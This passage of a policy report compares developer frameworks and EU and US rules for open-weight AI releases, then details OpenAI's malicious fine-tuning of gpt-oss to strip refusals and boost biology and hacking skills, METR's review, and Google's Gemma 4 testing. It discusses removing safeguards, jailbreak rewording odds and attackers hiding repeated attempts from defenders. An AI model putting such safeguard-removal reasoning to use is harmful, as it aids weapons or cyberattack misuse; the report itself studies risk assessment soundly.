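Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, refers to open release directly. When planning a model, Meta's staff record whether they intend it for internal use, limited or controlled deployment, closed release or open release, and this choice affects which tests they run. Meta also promises a preparedness report for "each closed or open Frontier AI release", setting out the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead.

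Meta commits to updating a report promptly when circumstances materially change its risk assessment, and gives the example of a model "transitioning from a closed deployment to an open release". The history of Muse Spark 1.2 matches this example almost exactly. Meta published a model card with detailed results alongside the Muse Spark weights, but its announcement promised the full evaluation report only "soon", so people could download the model before they could read Meta's full case for releasing it.

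Meta usually tests a version without safety measures first, and the result determines the model's risk level. That is a good starting point for an open model, because anyone who removes the refusals ends up with something similar. But the decision to release depends on the risk that remains with safeguards in place. For an open model, an estimate of that risk is of little use unless it accounts for people removing the safeguards. Meta does commit to considering how others might enhance a model's capabilities after release, which should include fine-tuning.

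In a separate description of the framework, Meta says its standards apply to open models, models with controlled API access and closed models, although an open model has fewer ways to meet them.

Wang oversees this process as chief AI officer. He and the director of alignment and risk assign each model's risk level and decide whether to release it. He also wants the world's open models to be American, so he has a stake in the outcome beyond safety. Meta's board has oversight.

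Meta evaluated Muse Spark Open under a document with a newer name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the details of version 2 may not have applied to that release.

It is unclear whether Mistral has a public framework of this kind. An analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) lists Mistral among the companies that supported the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must write a framework, but they only have to publish a summary in limited circumstances. Mistral could therefore have a detailed, unpublished policy on open weights that regulators can read.

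### A template with a firm limit

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes a much firmer rule in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. No company has to follow it, and METR cautions that the policy may not match its idea of an ideal framework.

The template sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if its expert-level guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. Such a model "would not be released with openly available weights". The developer cannot justify release by citing the model's benefits or other public models.

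The template has no equivalent sentence for hacking. But before releasing a model at that threshold, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants to use the advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use and ban offenders. The developer could not do any of this for a model that people run on their own machines, so the practical result is much the same.

METR also ties its biological threshold to three models from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Their developers had all taken precautions in case the models were dangerous. A new model that does about as well on biological tests counts as having reached the threshold, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human volunteers, suggests otherwise. Without such evidence, a model that now matched them in biology would have to stay closed under METR's rule,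 however far it was behind the best models of late 2026.

Outsiders can check whether a company has followed such a rule. If it publishes a model that scores above the line, it has broken its promise, whereas few people outside Google could tell whether Google had weighed benefits and risks properly. But once another developer has published an equally dangerous model, keeping the next one closed would prevent less harm, while researchers and hospitals would still lose the use of it. METR's template applies similar reasoning to security, dropping the special duty to guard a model's weights if the model is less capable than an open one already on the market.

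### The EU exemption for open-source models

Companies write their own frameworks and can change them, but the EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a model in the EU. Its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. They depend largely on how much computing went into training a model, which regulators measure in operations (single additions or multiplications). According to CSET, developers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations must provide documentation and respect copyright law.

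The EU AI Act treats a model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing "systemic risk", in effect a danger to society at large. The developer of such a model must also test it for these risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), presumably because anyone can inspect an open model, so there is less need for paperwork. The exemption does not cover copyright. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption ends at the level where the leading companies' releases tend to fall. Above that level, developers must test their models and reduce the risks even if the models are open.

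Developers rarely publish the total computation used to train a model, but a common rule of thumb puts it roughly at six operations per weight in use for each token of training text. By that estimate, a model would cross the 10^25-operation threshold when the number of training tokens exceeds about 10^25 divided by six times the number of weights in use.

| Open model | Weights in use per token | Training text needed to reach 10^25 operations |
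|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, larger version | about 5 billion | about 330 trillion tokens |
| Gemma 4, largest version | 31 billion | about 54 trillion tokens |
| Muse Glimmer | at most 30 billion | at least 55 trillion tokens |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | about 40 trillion tokens |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | about 32 trillion tokens |

Large open models from 2025 were typically trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. If the newer ones are similar, gpt-oss is far below the threshold, and Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer are probably below it too. Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 could be on either side. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of computing and which Mistral was still doing in October. Mistral Large 4 seems the most likely of the five to count as a systemic risk.

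CSET puts GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro above the legal line. Both are several generations old, so the best closed models from OpenAI and Google, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, are almost certainly above it too. Muse Wonder probably is as well. The cheaper closed models are harder to judge without training figures. The line therefore probably falls between Google's and OpenAI's open models and their best closed ones. It does not separate Mistral's open and closed models, because the preview Mistral sold and the weights it published are versions of the same model.

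A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations still needs a free and open-source licence to be exempt from the full documentation requirements. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence should qualify, but Muse Spark Open's probably does not, because companies with large revenues from the model need separate permission from Meta. Meta may therefore have to supply the full documentation for Spark Open even if the model is below the threshold.

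Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply with the EU rules. This longer deadline covers Mistral Large 2 and the original Llama models, but none of the five models qualifies for it. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, three days after the cut-off.

### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

The Act is vague about how a developer should reduce systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, therefore published the Code of Practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Signing is voluntary. Regulators presume that companies that follow the Code are complying with the Act, so signing reduces a company's work and legal uncertainty.

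The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must define risk levels in advance, always considering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The company may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable with a margin for people getting around the safeguards, and that margin ought to be large for an open model.

The code's security rules are similar to Google's exception. A company must protect a model's weights until it releases them publicly or retires the model, and it must find the risks acceptable before release. The code sets no level of danger at which open weights are banned and, like Google's framework, lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

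Some of the code's other duties suit open models well. Companies must watch for problems after release, which they can do by methods such as searching code repositories and social media and using evaluations by the wider community. None of these requires access to users' conversations. Companies must also give outside evaluators free access to their most advanced models, and publishing the weights is one permitted way to do this. The code's remedies for problems, such as restricting use or withdrawing a model from the market, are less useful once people have downloaded the weights.

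CSET reports that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the code in July 2025, while Meta announced that it would not sign. OpenAI has since presented its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the safety framework that the code requires. Meta must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way. If Muse Spark Open counts as a systemic risk, Meta will have to do this without the favourable presumption that signatories get.

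The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model, order a recall, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would work on a closed model, because the developer can switch it off for European customers, but not on copies of an open one. The Commission therefore has the most influence over an open release before publication, when the developer knows it may later have to defend its decision.

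### The US position

The US federal government has encouraged open weights. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described open models as strategically valuable, left the decision to release them to developers, and called on the government to create a supportive environment for those that do. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires major developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. By the rough estimates above, all five open models probably fall below that. The law also focuses on disclosure and does not forbid publishing weights.

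## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training it for misuse

Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran the kind of fine-tuning test that its Preparedness Framework suggests for open weights. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger of the two models, which has about 120 billion weights, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They tested the altered model and kept its weights private.

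MFT measures danger but does not reduce it. The weights that people downloaded came from the ordinary model, which MFT had not changed, so the test could have prevented misuse only if its results had led OpenAI not to publish. *OpenAI publishes new open models*, a report from the German news site heise, nonetheless described the procedure as aiming to prevent misuse for weapons or cyberattacks.

### Why testing only the released version misleads

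One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI built it with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that has worked on dangerous pathogens for national security purposes. Human experts score about 20 percent on the test. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning (MFT), it scored higher than the experts.

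Publishing only the score of zero would suggest that gpt-oss was useless for making biological weapons. That score measures the refusal training, which an attacker can remove, not the model's underlying knowledge. A zero would mean more for a closed model, which users cannot freely retrain. Yet according to Wallace and colleagues, the makers of earlier open models, including Gemma and Llama 3, had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

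The problem seems to be worse in larger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested the biochemical and hacking skills of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights, before and after removing their safeguards. Removing the safeguards substantially increased dangerous capabilities, with larger increases in the larger models. If the pattern continues beyond the sizes they tested, refusal scores will be even less informative for Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4, which are several times larger than gpt-oss.

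### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The result of a worst-case test depends on how capable the imitated attacker is. Wallace and colleagues gave their attacker a seven-figure computing budget, technical expertise, a good knowledge of machine learning, software for large-scale training and the ability to collect specialised data, but not the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

A group that could build its own gpt-oss would gain little from OpenAI's, so the release matters most to people who can improve a good model but not create one. Computing budget may not be what separates the two groups. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, a typical rental price in 2025, that comes to roughly $4 million to $6 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The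 imagined attacker must therefore lack mostly data, experience and money for the failed experiments that come before a successful run, as most groups probably do.

In other respects, OpenAI gave its simulated attacker more advantages than a real one would have. The team used the reinforcement-learning system behind OpenAI's closed reasoning models and ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting. Assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. These advantages raise the estimate, which is appropriate for a worst-case test.

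### Removing refusals and adding skill

Part of MFT consisted of removing the model's refusals, which mainly gives an attacker access to what the model can already do.

The team also tried to make the model better at dangerous tasks. For biology, it trained the model on specialist questions and on searching the web, because OpenAI had found earlier that web access substantially raises scores on such tests. It added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. In early trials, this was the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts. For hacking, the team trained the model on security puzzles, with access to a command line and a web browser.

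Much of this material also has legitimate uses. A laboratory that fine-tuned gpt-oss to help its own biologists could accidentally produce a more dangerous model, and Wallace and colleagues include this possibility in their account of the threat.

OpenAI's researchers did not expect the misuse training to change gpt-oss's general ability dramatically, since the model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release. They also considered whether publishing the procedure would help attackers, and decided to describe it only in outline, judging that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk at that level of detail.

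### The biology results

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. Most of them ask about ordinary laboratory work and stand in for the dangerous kind.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after MFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that experts rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two baselines |
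| ProtocolQA (open-ended) | Explain how to fix a faulty version of a published protocol | 54%; the median expert scored 42% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in protocols that are not available online | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below the baseline |

A "strong individual expert" here means one whose score is at the 80th percentile of the experts. The experts behind these baselines held doctorates and had at least a year of laboratory experience, but there were only 19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. In OpenAI's paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the 54 percent on ProtocolQA as the 80th-percentile score, but the company calls it the consensus score in the model card.

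The fine-tuned model did well on questions that someone could answer from reading, but badly on working out why an experiment had failed. A novice trying to grow a pathogen would need a lot of help with failed experiments. The model also cannot read images, so a user could not show it a photograph of a failed culture.

OpenAI mainly compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below the High threshold in biology. It used a version trained to comply with every request, so that refusals would not lower o3's scores. In the paper, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 leads on Tacit Knowledge too. Small differences are expected because the card covers the final release and the paper covers a slightly earlier version. Some of the tests have margins of error of several points, so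 a one-point lead in either direction means little.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. They covered work with particular pathogens, basic methods of molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, which also had web access for the comparison. SecureBio then tried the models on longer design tasks and probed them by hand. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 in this work and showed less depth.

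Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of the web. Using more computing power to answer questions did not help. The score stayed about the same when the researchers had several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question and took the most common answer.

### The hacking results

OpenAI expected catastrophic cyberattacks to come mainly from skilled groups that use AI to automate their work on a large scale. The hacking tests therefore measured how much of an attack the model could carry out by itself. Some were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Others required the model to complete a chain of steps on simulated computer networks.

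The team trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges and reserved a professional-level set for the final test. It blocked websites containing solutions so the model could not look them up. Malicious fine-tuning (MFT) appeared to raise the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. According to the model card, the fine-tuned version scored 3 percentage points below o3.

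None of the models, including o3, completed any of the five simulated networks unaided. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison, but expected that a security professional could solve all five. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imply that models had some success when testers gave them a rough plan of attack, but the company's model card reports none.

The methods that had worked in biology helped little with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74 percent of cases and found something helpful by browsing in only 4 percent. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or abandoning a promising approach too early, problems that had little to do with security.

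This is only partly reassuring. If gpt-oss fell short at hacking because it is weak at long tasks in general, a model that is better at long tasks should also be better at hacking, even if its developer never trains it for hacking.

### What 367 attempts would mean for an attacker

An attacker can also let a model try the same task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 20 percent, that chance exceeds 75 percent by the seventh attempt.

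Repeated attempts by one model are not independent, because a model that misreads a puzzle once is likely to misread it again. Wallace and colleagues therefore replaced k in the formula with k^α, where a lower α means extra attempts add less. In the made-up example with a 20 percent chance, an α of about 0.31 would raise the number of attempts needed from seven to 367.

The researchers fitted this formula to the real scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. They call the estimate naive. The model card describes 16 runs per challenge, so if the fit relied on runs like those, 367 is far outside the range OpenAI measured.

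Needing hundreds of attempts is a serious handicap for someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed. Each failure can leave an odd entry in a log, crash a service or lock an account, and the defenders may need to notice only one. Wallace and colleagues think this would probably deter attackers who must stay hidden.

Needing 367 attempts is much less of an obstacle to someone searching open-source code for flaws. That attacker can run the software on their own machines, where nobody sees the failures and the main expense is computing. They could then use any flaw they found against a live system in far fewer attempts. Open weights also help this attacker, because a developer running a closed model would have a chance to notice one customer attacking the same program 367 times.

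### From the results to the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High capability level in biology or hacking, even after fine-tuning with the company's own training system. A High rating would have almost entirely ruled out publication under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also made a separate argument about marginal risk, concluding that gpt-oss would add little to the biological capabilities of existing open models.

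Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They did not aim to determine the risk level themselves, because OpenAI also considers threat models and available safeguards. In the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they replaced the sentence about the decision with one saying they believe the net new harm from the release "is limited".

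The comparison with o3 supports the argument that fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, which is below High, so gpt-oss is below High too. The tests provide decent evidence about how the models compare, but weaker evidence that o3 was below High, since that was itself a judgement about a model near the threshold.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned that judgement in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He guessed there was a 25 percent chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High, and a 35 percent chance that o3 would. He thought the tests showed fairly strongly that gpt-oss was not much more useful for biological attacks than other open models, but that they did not rule out High.

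Greenblatt's percentages are personal guesses. He still tentatively supported the release, even though he estimated perhaps 2,000 expected deaths from bioterrorism. He thought it would prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run, partly because safety researchers could study the weights. People can therefore support OpenAI's decision without accepting that its tests settled whether the model reached High capability.

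### METR's review of the method

Before running the final experiments, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. METR (2025) published an account of its review that October.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before it was published. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and a confidential draft. The reference concerned OpenAI's criteria for High, the subject METR was least satisfied with.

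The agreed scope was narrow. OpenAI accepted recommendations about drawing out or measuring catastrophic capabilities if it could carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The reviewers first saw results from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had already tried MFT. They also received descriptions of the training data and had one hour to question the researchers. OpenAI then took their comments into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

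METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Corrected a version that had overstated performance and tested all the models again |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added exercises in finding errors in protocols |
| Show how scores change with more computing per answer | Published such plots |
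| State the attacker's assumed budget, skills and data | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version with only the refusals removed |
| Give clear criteria for High and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the request for criteria as partly addressed. METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of the 17, but the figures in METR's own table add up to eight. The request for criteria probably explains the difference, because OpenAI lists it as implemented and METR's table counts only full implementation. The model card gives only combined figures for all the reviewers: OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones.

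OpenAI explained why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations. One reviewer wanted it to stop using ProtocolQA in its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test still gave a safety signal that no other test did, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. It also declined to repeat every test with a system that generates several answers and picks the best, because it had tried something similar in places and expected little further gain. The third recommendation was to run a comparison in which open models' answers replaced closed models' refusals. OpenAI thought this would reveal little because closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions.

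The review improved the tests. For example, the correction to ProtocolQA removed an error in one of the most important measurements. Greenblatt praised OpenAI's choice of reviewers but noted that it was unclear what they thought of the overall interpretation of the results. METR's account does not resolve this, because judging the release was not part of its task.

### The unpublished criteria for "High"

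The Preparedness Framework defines High capability in biology in words, so to apply the definition OpenAI has to decide which tests count, which experts a model must beat and how many tests it must pass.

On Tacit Knowledge, gpt-oss passed the baseline for a strong individual expert but fell short of the experts' consensus, so the same score could count for or against a High rating depending on the baseline chosen. ProtocolQA mattered even more. METR noted that it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so much seemed to depend on a single test of 108 questions. TroubleshootingBench has since added some independent support, because o3 fell short of the expert baseline there too.

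OpenAI has published some of its criteria, such as the "indicative threshold" of 36.4 percent on TroubleshootingBench, but not a rule for combining the test results. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI described its decision as a holistic process that also considers threat models and safeguards. METR asked again after the paper came out, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

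Pre-registration means writing down a criterion before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. It reassures outsiders only if they can see the record. METR suggested that a company could update its thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of tests. If OpenAI did this, it could still use its judgement in the final decision, as its framework allows, but it would have to explain any departure from the thresholds.

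Without the criteria, an outsider can check most of the comparison between gpt-oss and o3, but not how either model compared with the High threshold. This seems the most serious weakness in OpenAI's published case, and it would have been one of the easiest to fix.

### What the tests may have missed

Wallace and colleagues describe their work as a study of worst-case risk, but they accept that their tests may not have reached it. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking data, for instance, contained many cryptography puzzles but no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. A determined attacker might collect better data or have several AI agents divide up the work, an approach that has improved results in other research. More training on biology texts, including those OpenAI had filtered out of the original data, might also add to the model's knowledge.

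For hacking, OpenAI tried several other techniques, but none improved the score by more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to the level of o3. In biology, Greenblatt thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for a low or moderate amount of effort. The result probably shows what a very competent team could achieve in a limited time, and a group that spent a year on the problem might do better.

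OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology but tested the rival open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 without malicious fine-tuning (MFT), because it lacked the capacity to train them all. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what the rivals could do. They argue that it makes their conclusion safer, since a rival that matches gpt-oss without MFT must be at least as capable. This reasoning is right for the comparison but has no bearing on how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms.

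OpenAI also did no MFT for the third area in its framework, AI that speeds up AI research, because it judged that gpt-oss was not close to High there and that a little more training was unlikely to change this. High in this area means a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI did run its usual tests in this area on the released model and on a version without refusals, and both fell clearly short of High. These results make the lack of MFT seem less worrying, at least for a model of that strength.

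A company richer than the imagined attacker could take gpt-oss further. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate reasons and then publishes its own weights. An attacker who started from that model would need much less money. OpenAI treated this case as out of scope. Wallace and colleagues recognise that harmless fine-tuning can raise dangerous skills, but they estimate the risk only up to the seven-figure budget. This is a significant omission, because OpenAI published the weights partly so that other organisations would build on them.

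The tests also don't closely resemble real weapons work. In a reply to Greenblatt's post, a reader with laboratory experience pointed out that much of the skill required is physical and hard to write down, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample. A model could score well on every written test and still leave a novice unable to grow anything. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make such weapons. The company has worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory to study AI's role in practical laboratory work.

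Some errors may have made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Another reader argued that OpenAI had tuned it so heavily towards standard tests that its scores overstated its ability, and that in practice it invented facts too often to be much use. OpenAI's own figures partly support this. Without web access, gpt-oss gave wrong answers to 78 percent of the questions in one test of factual knowledge. An attacker following instructions from such a model would have trouble knowing which steps to trust, although web access reduces the problem.

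### What OpenAI has done since

In October 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, two models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify text by rules the user supplies. For these models, OpenAI relied on its earlier worst-case estimates for gpt-oss, because it had added no biology or hacking data in training them. This seems reasonable, since an attacker could already start from the original gpt-oss, and learning to classify text should not make a model much better at laboratory work.

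OpenAI's closed models have become much more capable since 2025. When the company released gpt-oss, it considered even its best models well below High in hacking. Eleven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in a new family as High in both hacking and biology, including Luna, the cheapest. None reached High for speeding up AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking.

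SecureBio has continued to test OpenAI's models before release. For the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions so that testers could see more of what the model could do. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored higher on three of SecureBio's benchmarks than any model SecureBio had previously tested.

Because of this progress, one part of the gpt-oss argument no longer works. In 2025, if an open model scored lower than o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, OpenAI could treat that as evidence that the open model was below the High threshold. In 2026, an open model could score lower than Astra and still be High, or even Critical. OpenAI would need to compare it with a model known to be below the threshold, or measure it against the threshold directly. Outsiders could follow an argument based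 on direct measurement only if OpenAI published its criteria.

Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would then need new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning, along with stronger defences in society.

OpenAI's estimate of what fine-tuning could do to gpt-oss also depends on the training methods of August 2025. Anyone who has the published files can apply any better method developed since then. An attacker in late 2026 would probably start with one of the stronger open models released after gpt-oss, and OpenAI's tests don't show what fine-tuning could do to those.

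## What Google, Meta and Mistral test before an open release

Google published the first Gemma 4 weights in April 2026 and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* in July. According to the report, Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini, all testing took place without safety filters, and models of every size produced "minimal policy violations". Google gives no violation rates and no results for chemical weapons, biological weapons or hacking. It also doesn't describe testing a version fine-tuned for misuse, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

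### What Google measured

Google's policies forbid child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. "Dangerous content" includes instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so help with growing a pathogen would presumably violate them. Google tested Gemma 4 with both automated and human evaluations, and reports that it improved on earlier Gemma models in every category while seldom refusing requests without good reason.

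Testing without filters makes sense for an open model, because a downloaded copy has none unless the user adds one. But Google's testers seem to have left the refusal training in place, since the company describes no version without it. Wallace and colleagues criticised this approach in earlier open releases, including Gemma. Google now also writes "minimal" where it used to give numbers.

The missing numbers matter even for a user who cannot fine-tune the model. A company could describe a failure rate of either 1 percent or 0.01 percent as minimal. If a model gives a forbidden answer to 1 percent of harmful requests, someone who rewords a request 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one such answer, assuming the attempts are independent. At 0.01 percent, the chance is about 1 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. The measured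 rate also depends on how hard the testers tried, because a model can refuse a blunt question more easily than a carefully built jailbreak. Google does not describe the questions it used.

Google reports safety results for text and image inputs. Three of the five Gemma 4 sizes also accept audio, but the safety section does not mention it. Google may have tested spoken requests and left out the results, or it may have assumed that a model would treat them like typed ones.

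Google publishes Gemma 4 in two forms, pre-trained and instruction-tuned, but the safety section of Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, discusses aligning "our fine-tuned models" and gives no separate results for the pre-trained ones. The instruction-tuned form is trained to answer questions and follow Google's policies. The pre-trained form is the base model, so it should have little refusal training for anyone to remove. It is awkward to use because it tends to continue a piece of text instead of answering a question, but someone who knows how to fine-tune models can turn it into an assistant. Google did filter the pre-training data to reduce unsafe output, which may limit what the model learned.

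The card adds little else to the technical report except that Google filtered out child sexual abuse material at several stages of preparing the data. Its evaluation results closely follow the report's wording and also give no rates.

### "The same evaluations" as Gemini

Google's claim that Gemma 4 had the same safety evaluations as Gemini could mean two things.

It could refer to the content policies, which apply to all of Google's generative models. In that case, Google asked Gemma and Gemini similar harmful questions and counted the answers that broke the policies. That would fairly test how the two behave in ordinary use, but it would show little about whether either could help someone build a weapon.

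Google's testing of Gemma 4 could also have included the tests for dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Safety Framework. Google evidently runs these tests on Gemini, since it needed some measure of the model's skill in biology to decide on precautions for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. If Gemma 4 went through the same tests, Google has the scores and chose not to include them in the report.

The report's only sentence about the framework fits either reading. Google writes that it balances "development speed with targeted safety testing" while upholding the framework's commitments. It cites the framework's original 2024 announcement, although version 3.0 was in force when Gemma 4 came out and version 3.1 was in force when the report came out. Google may just not have updated an old reference, but readers cannot tell which thresholds it applied, or whether it thought Gemma 4 capable enough to need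 the full assessment.

Google also writes that it shares open models only when "confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". The report contains no estimate of the risks, so outsiders cannot follow Google's reasoning.

### The case for testing a small model less

Google may have had a good reason to do less testing than OpenAI. Malicious fine-tuning takes specialist staff, special training data and a lot of computing time. Showing that a model is far below a dangerous level can take less work. A company could remove the model's refusals, run one or two biology and hacking tests, and stop there if the scores were low. Gemma 4's largest version has 31 billion weights, and Google presents Gemini as the stronger family. If Gemini is below a threshold in some area, a much weaker model should be too.

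OpenAI reasoned similarly when it skipped misuse training for AI research skills, but it published ordinary test results showing how far gpt-oss fell short. Google has published nothing comparable for Gemma 4. The technical report does not even compare the model's general abilities with Gemini's. Its benchmark tables compare Gemma 4 with Gemma 3, and its table of Arena votes lists open models plus a single closed one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, Fable 5 led that ranking with 1508 points, against 1451 for the largest Gemma 4. That is a modest lead, which means voters would prefer Fable 5's answer about 58 percent of the time. But people on Arena mostly vote on everyday questions, so the gap could be much wider on difficult laboratory or security work.

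Nor can Google safely assume that Gemma 4 is harmless because Gemma 3 was. Google's own scores show how much changed in one generation, especially in programming:

| Test | Gemma 3, 27 billion | Gemma 4, 12 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, a rating for competitive programming | 110 | 1659 | 2150 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 29.1% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| SciCode, programming for scientific research | 21% | 38% | 43% |
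| Terminal-Bench Hard, jobs done by typing commands | 4% | 18% | 36% |

None of the tests measures hacking, and a model that programs well may not be good at hacking. The last row is the most relevant to security, since gpt-oss failed OpenAI's hacking tests mostly because it was generally weak at long tasks. A model that completes nine times as many difficult command-line jobs as its predecessor has probably overcome some of that weakness.

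Gemma 4 was also well ahead of gpt-oss on Arena when it came out. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had tested gpt-oss more heavily than Google tested Gemma 4. This makes it harder to argue that Gemma 4 was obviously too weak to need the heavier testing. However, Arena votes are poor evidence about biology, and gpt-oss has almost four times as many weights, which may help it store specialist facts.

Outsiders therefore cannot check the argument for lighter testing, though it may well be correct. Even METR's simple rule requires a biology score, which the technical report does not include. The rule compares a new model's biology results with those of three models from 2025.

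Researchers can download Gemma 4 and test it, which is an advantage of open weights. They can remove the refusals, try to add new skills through training and publish what they find. But they can do this only after the release, when Google can no longer reverse it. Some of the most useful biology tests are private, including several that OpenAI used on gpt-oss, and independent researchers seldom have a seven-figure computing budget. Their tests can show what Gemma 4 is able to do, but not what Google knew when it published the model.

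Publishing a table of perhaps half a dozen scores would take Google little work if it has already run the tests. The scores, from a version of Gemma 4 with its refusals removed, would show roughly how far the model is from the thresholds. The table need not include the test questions or any hazardous detail.

### Meta: full reports on the closed versions

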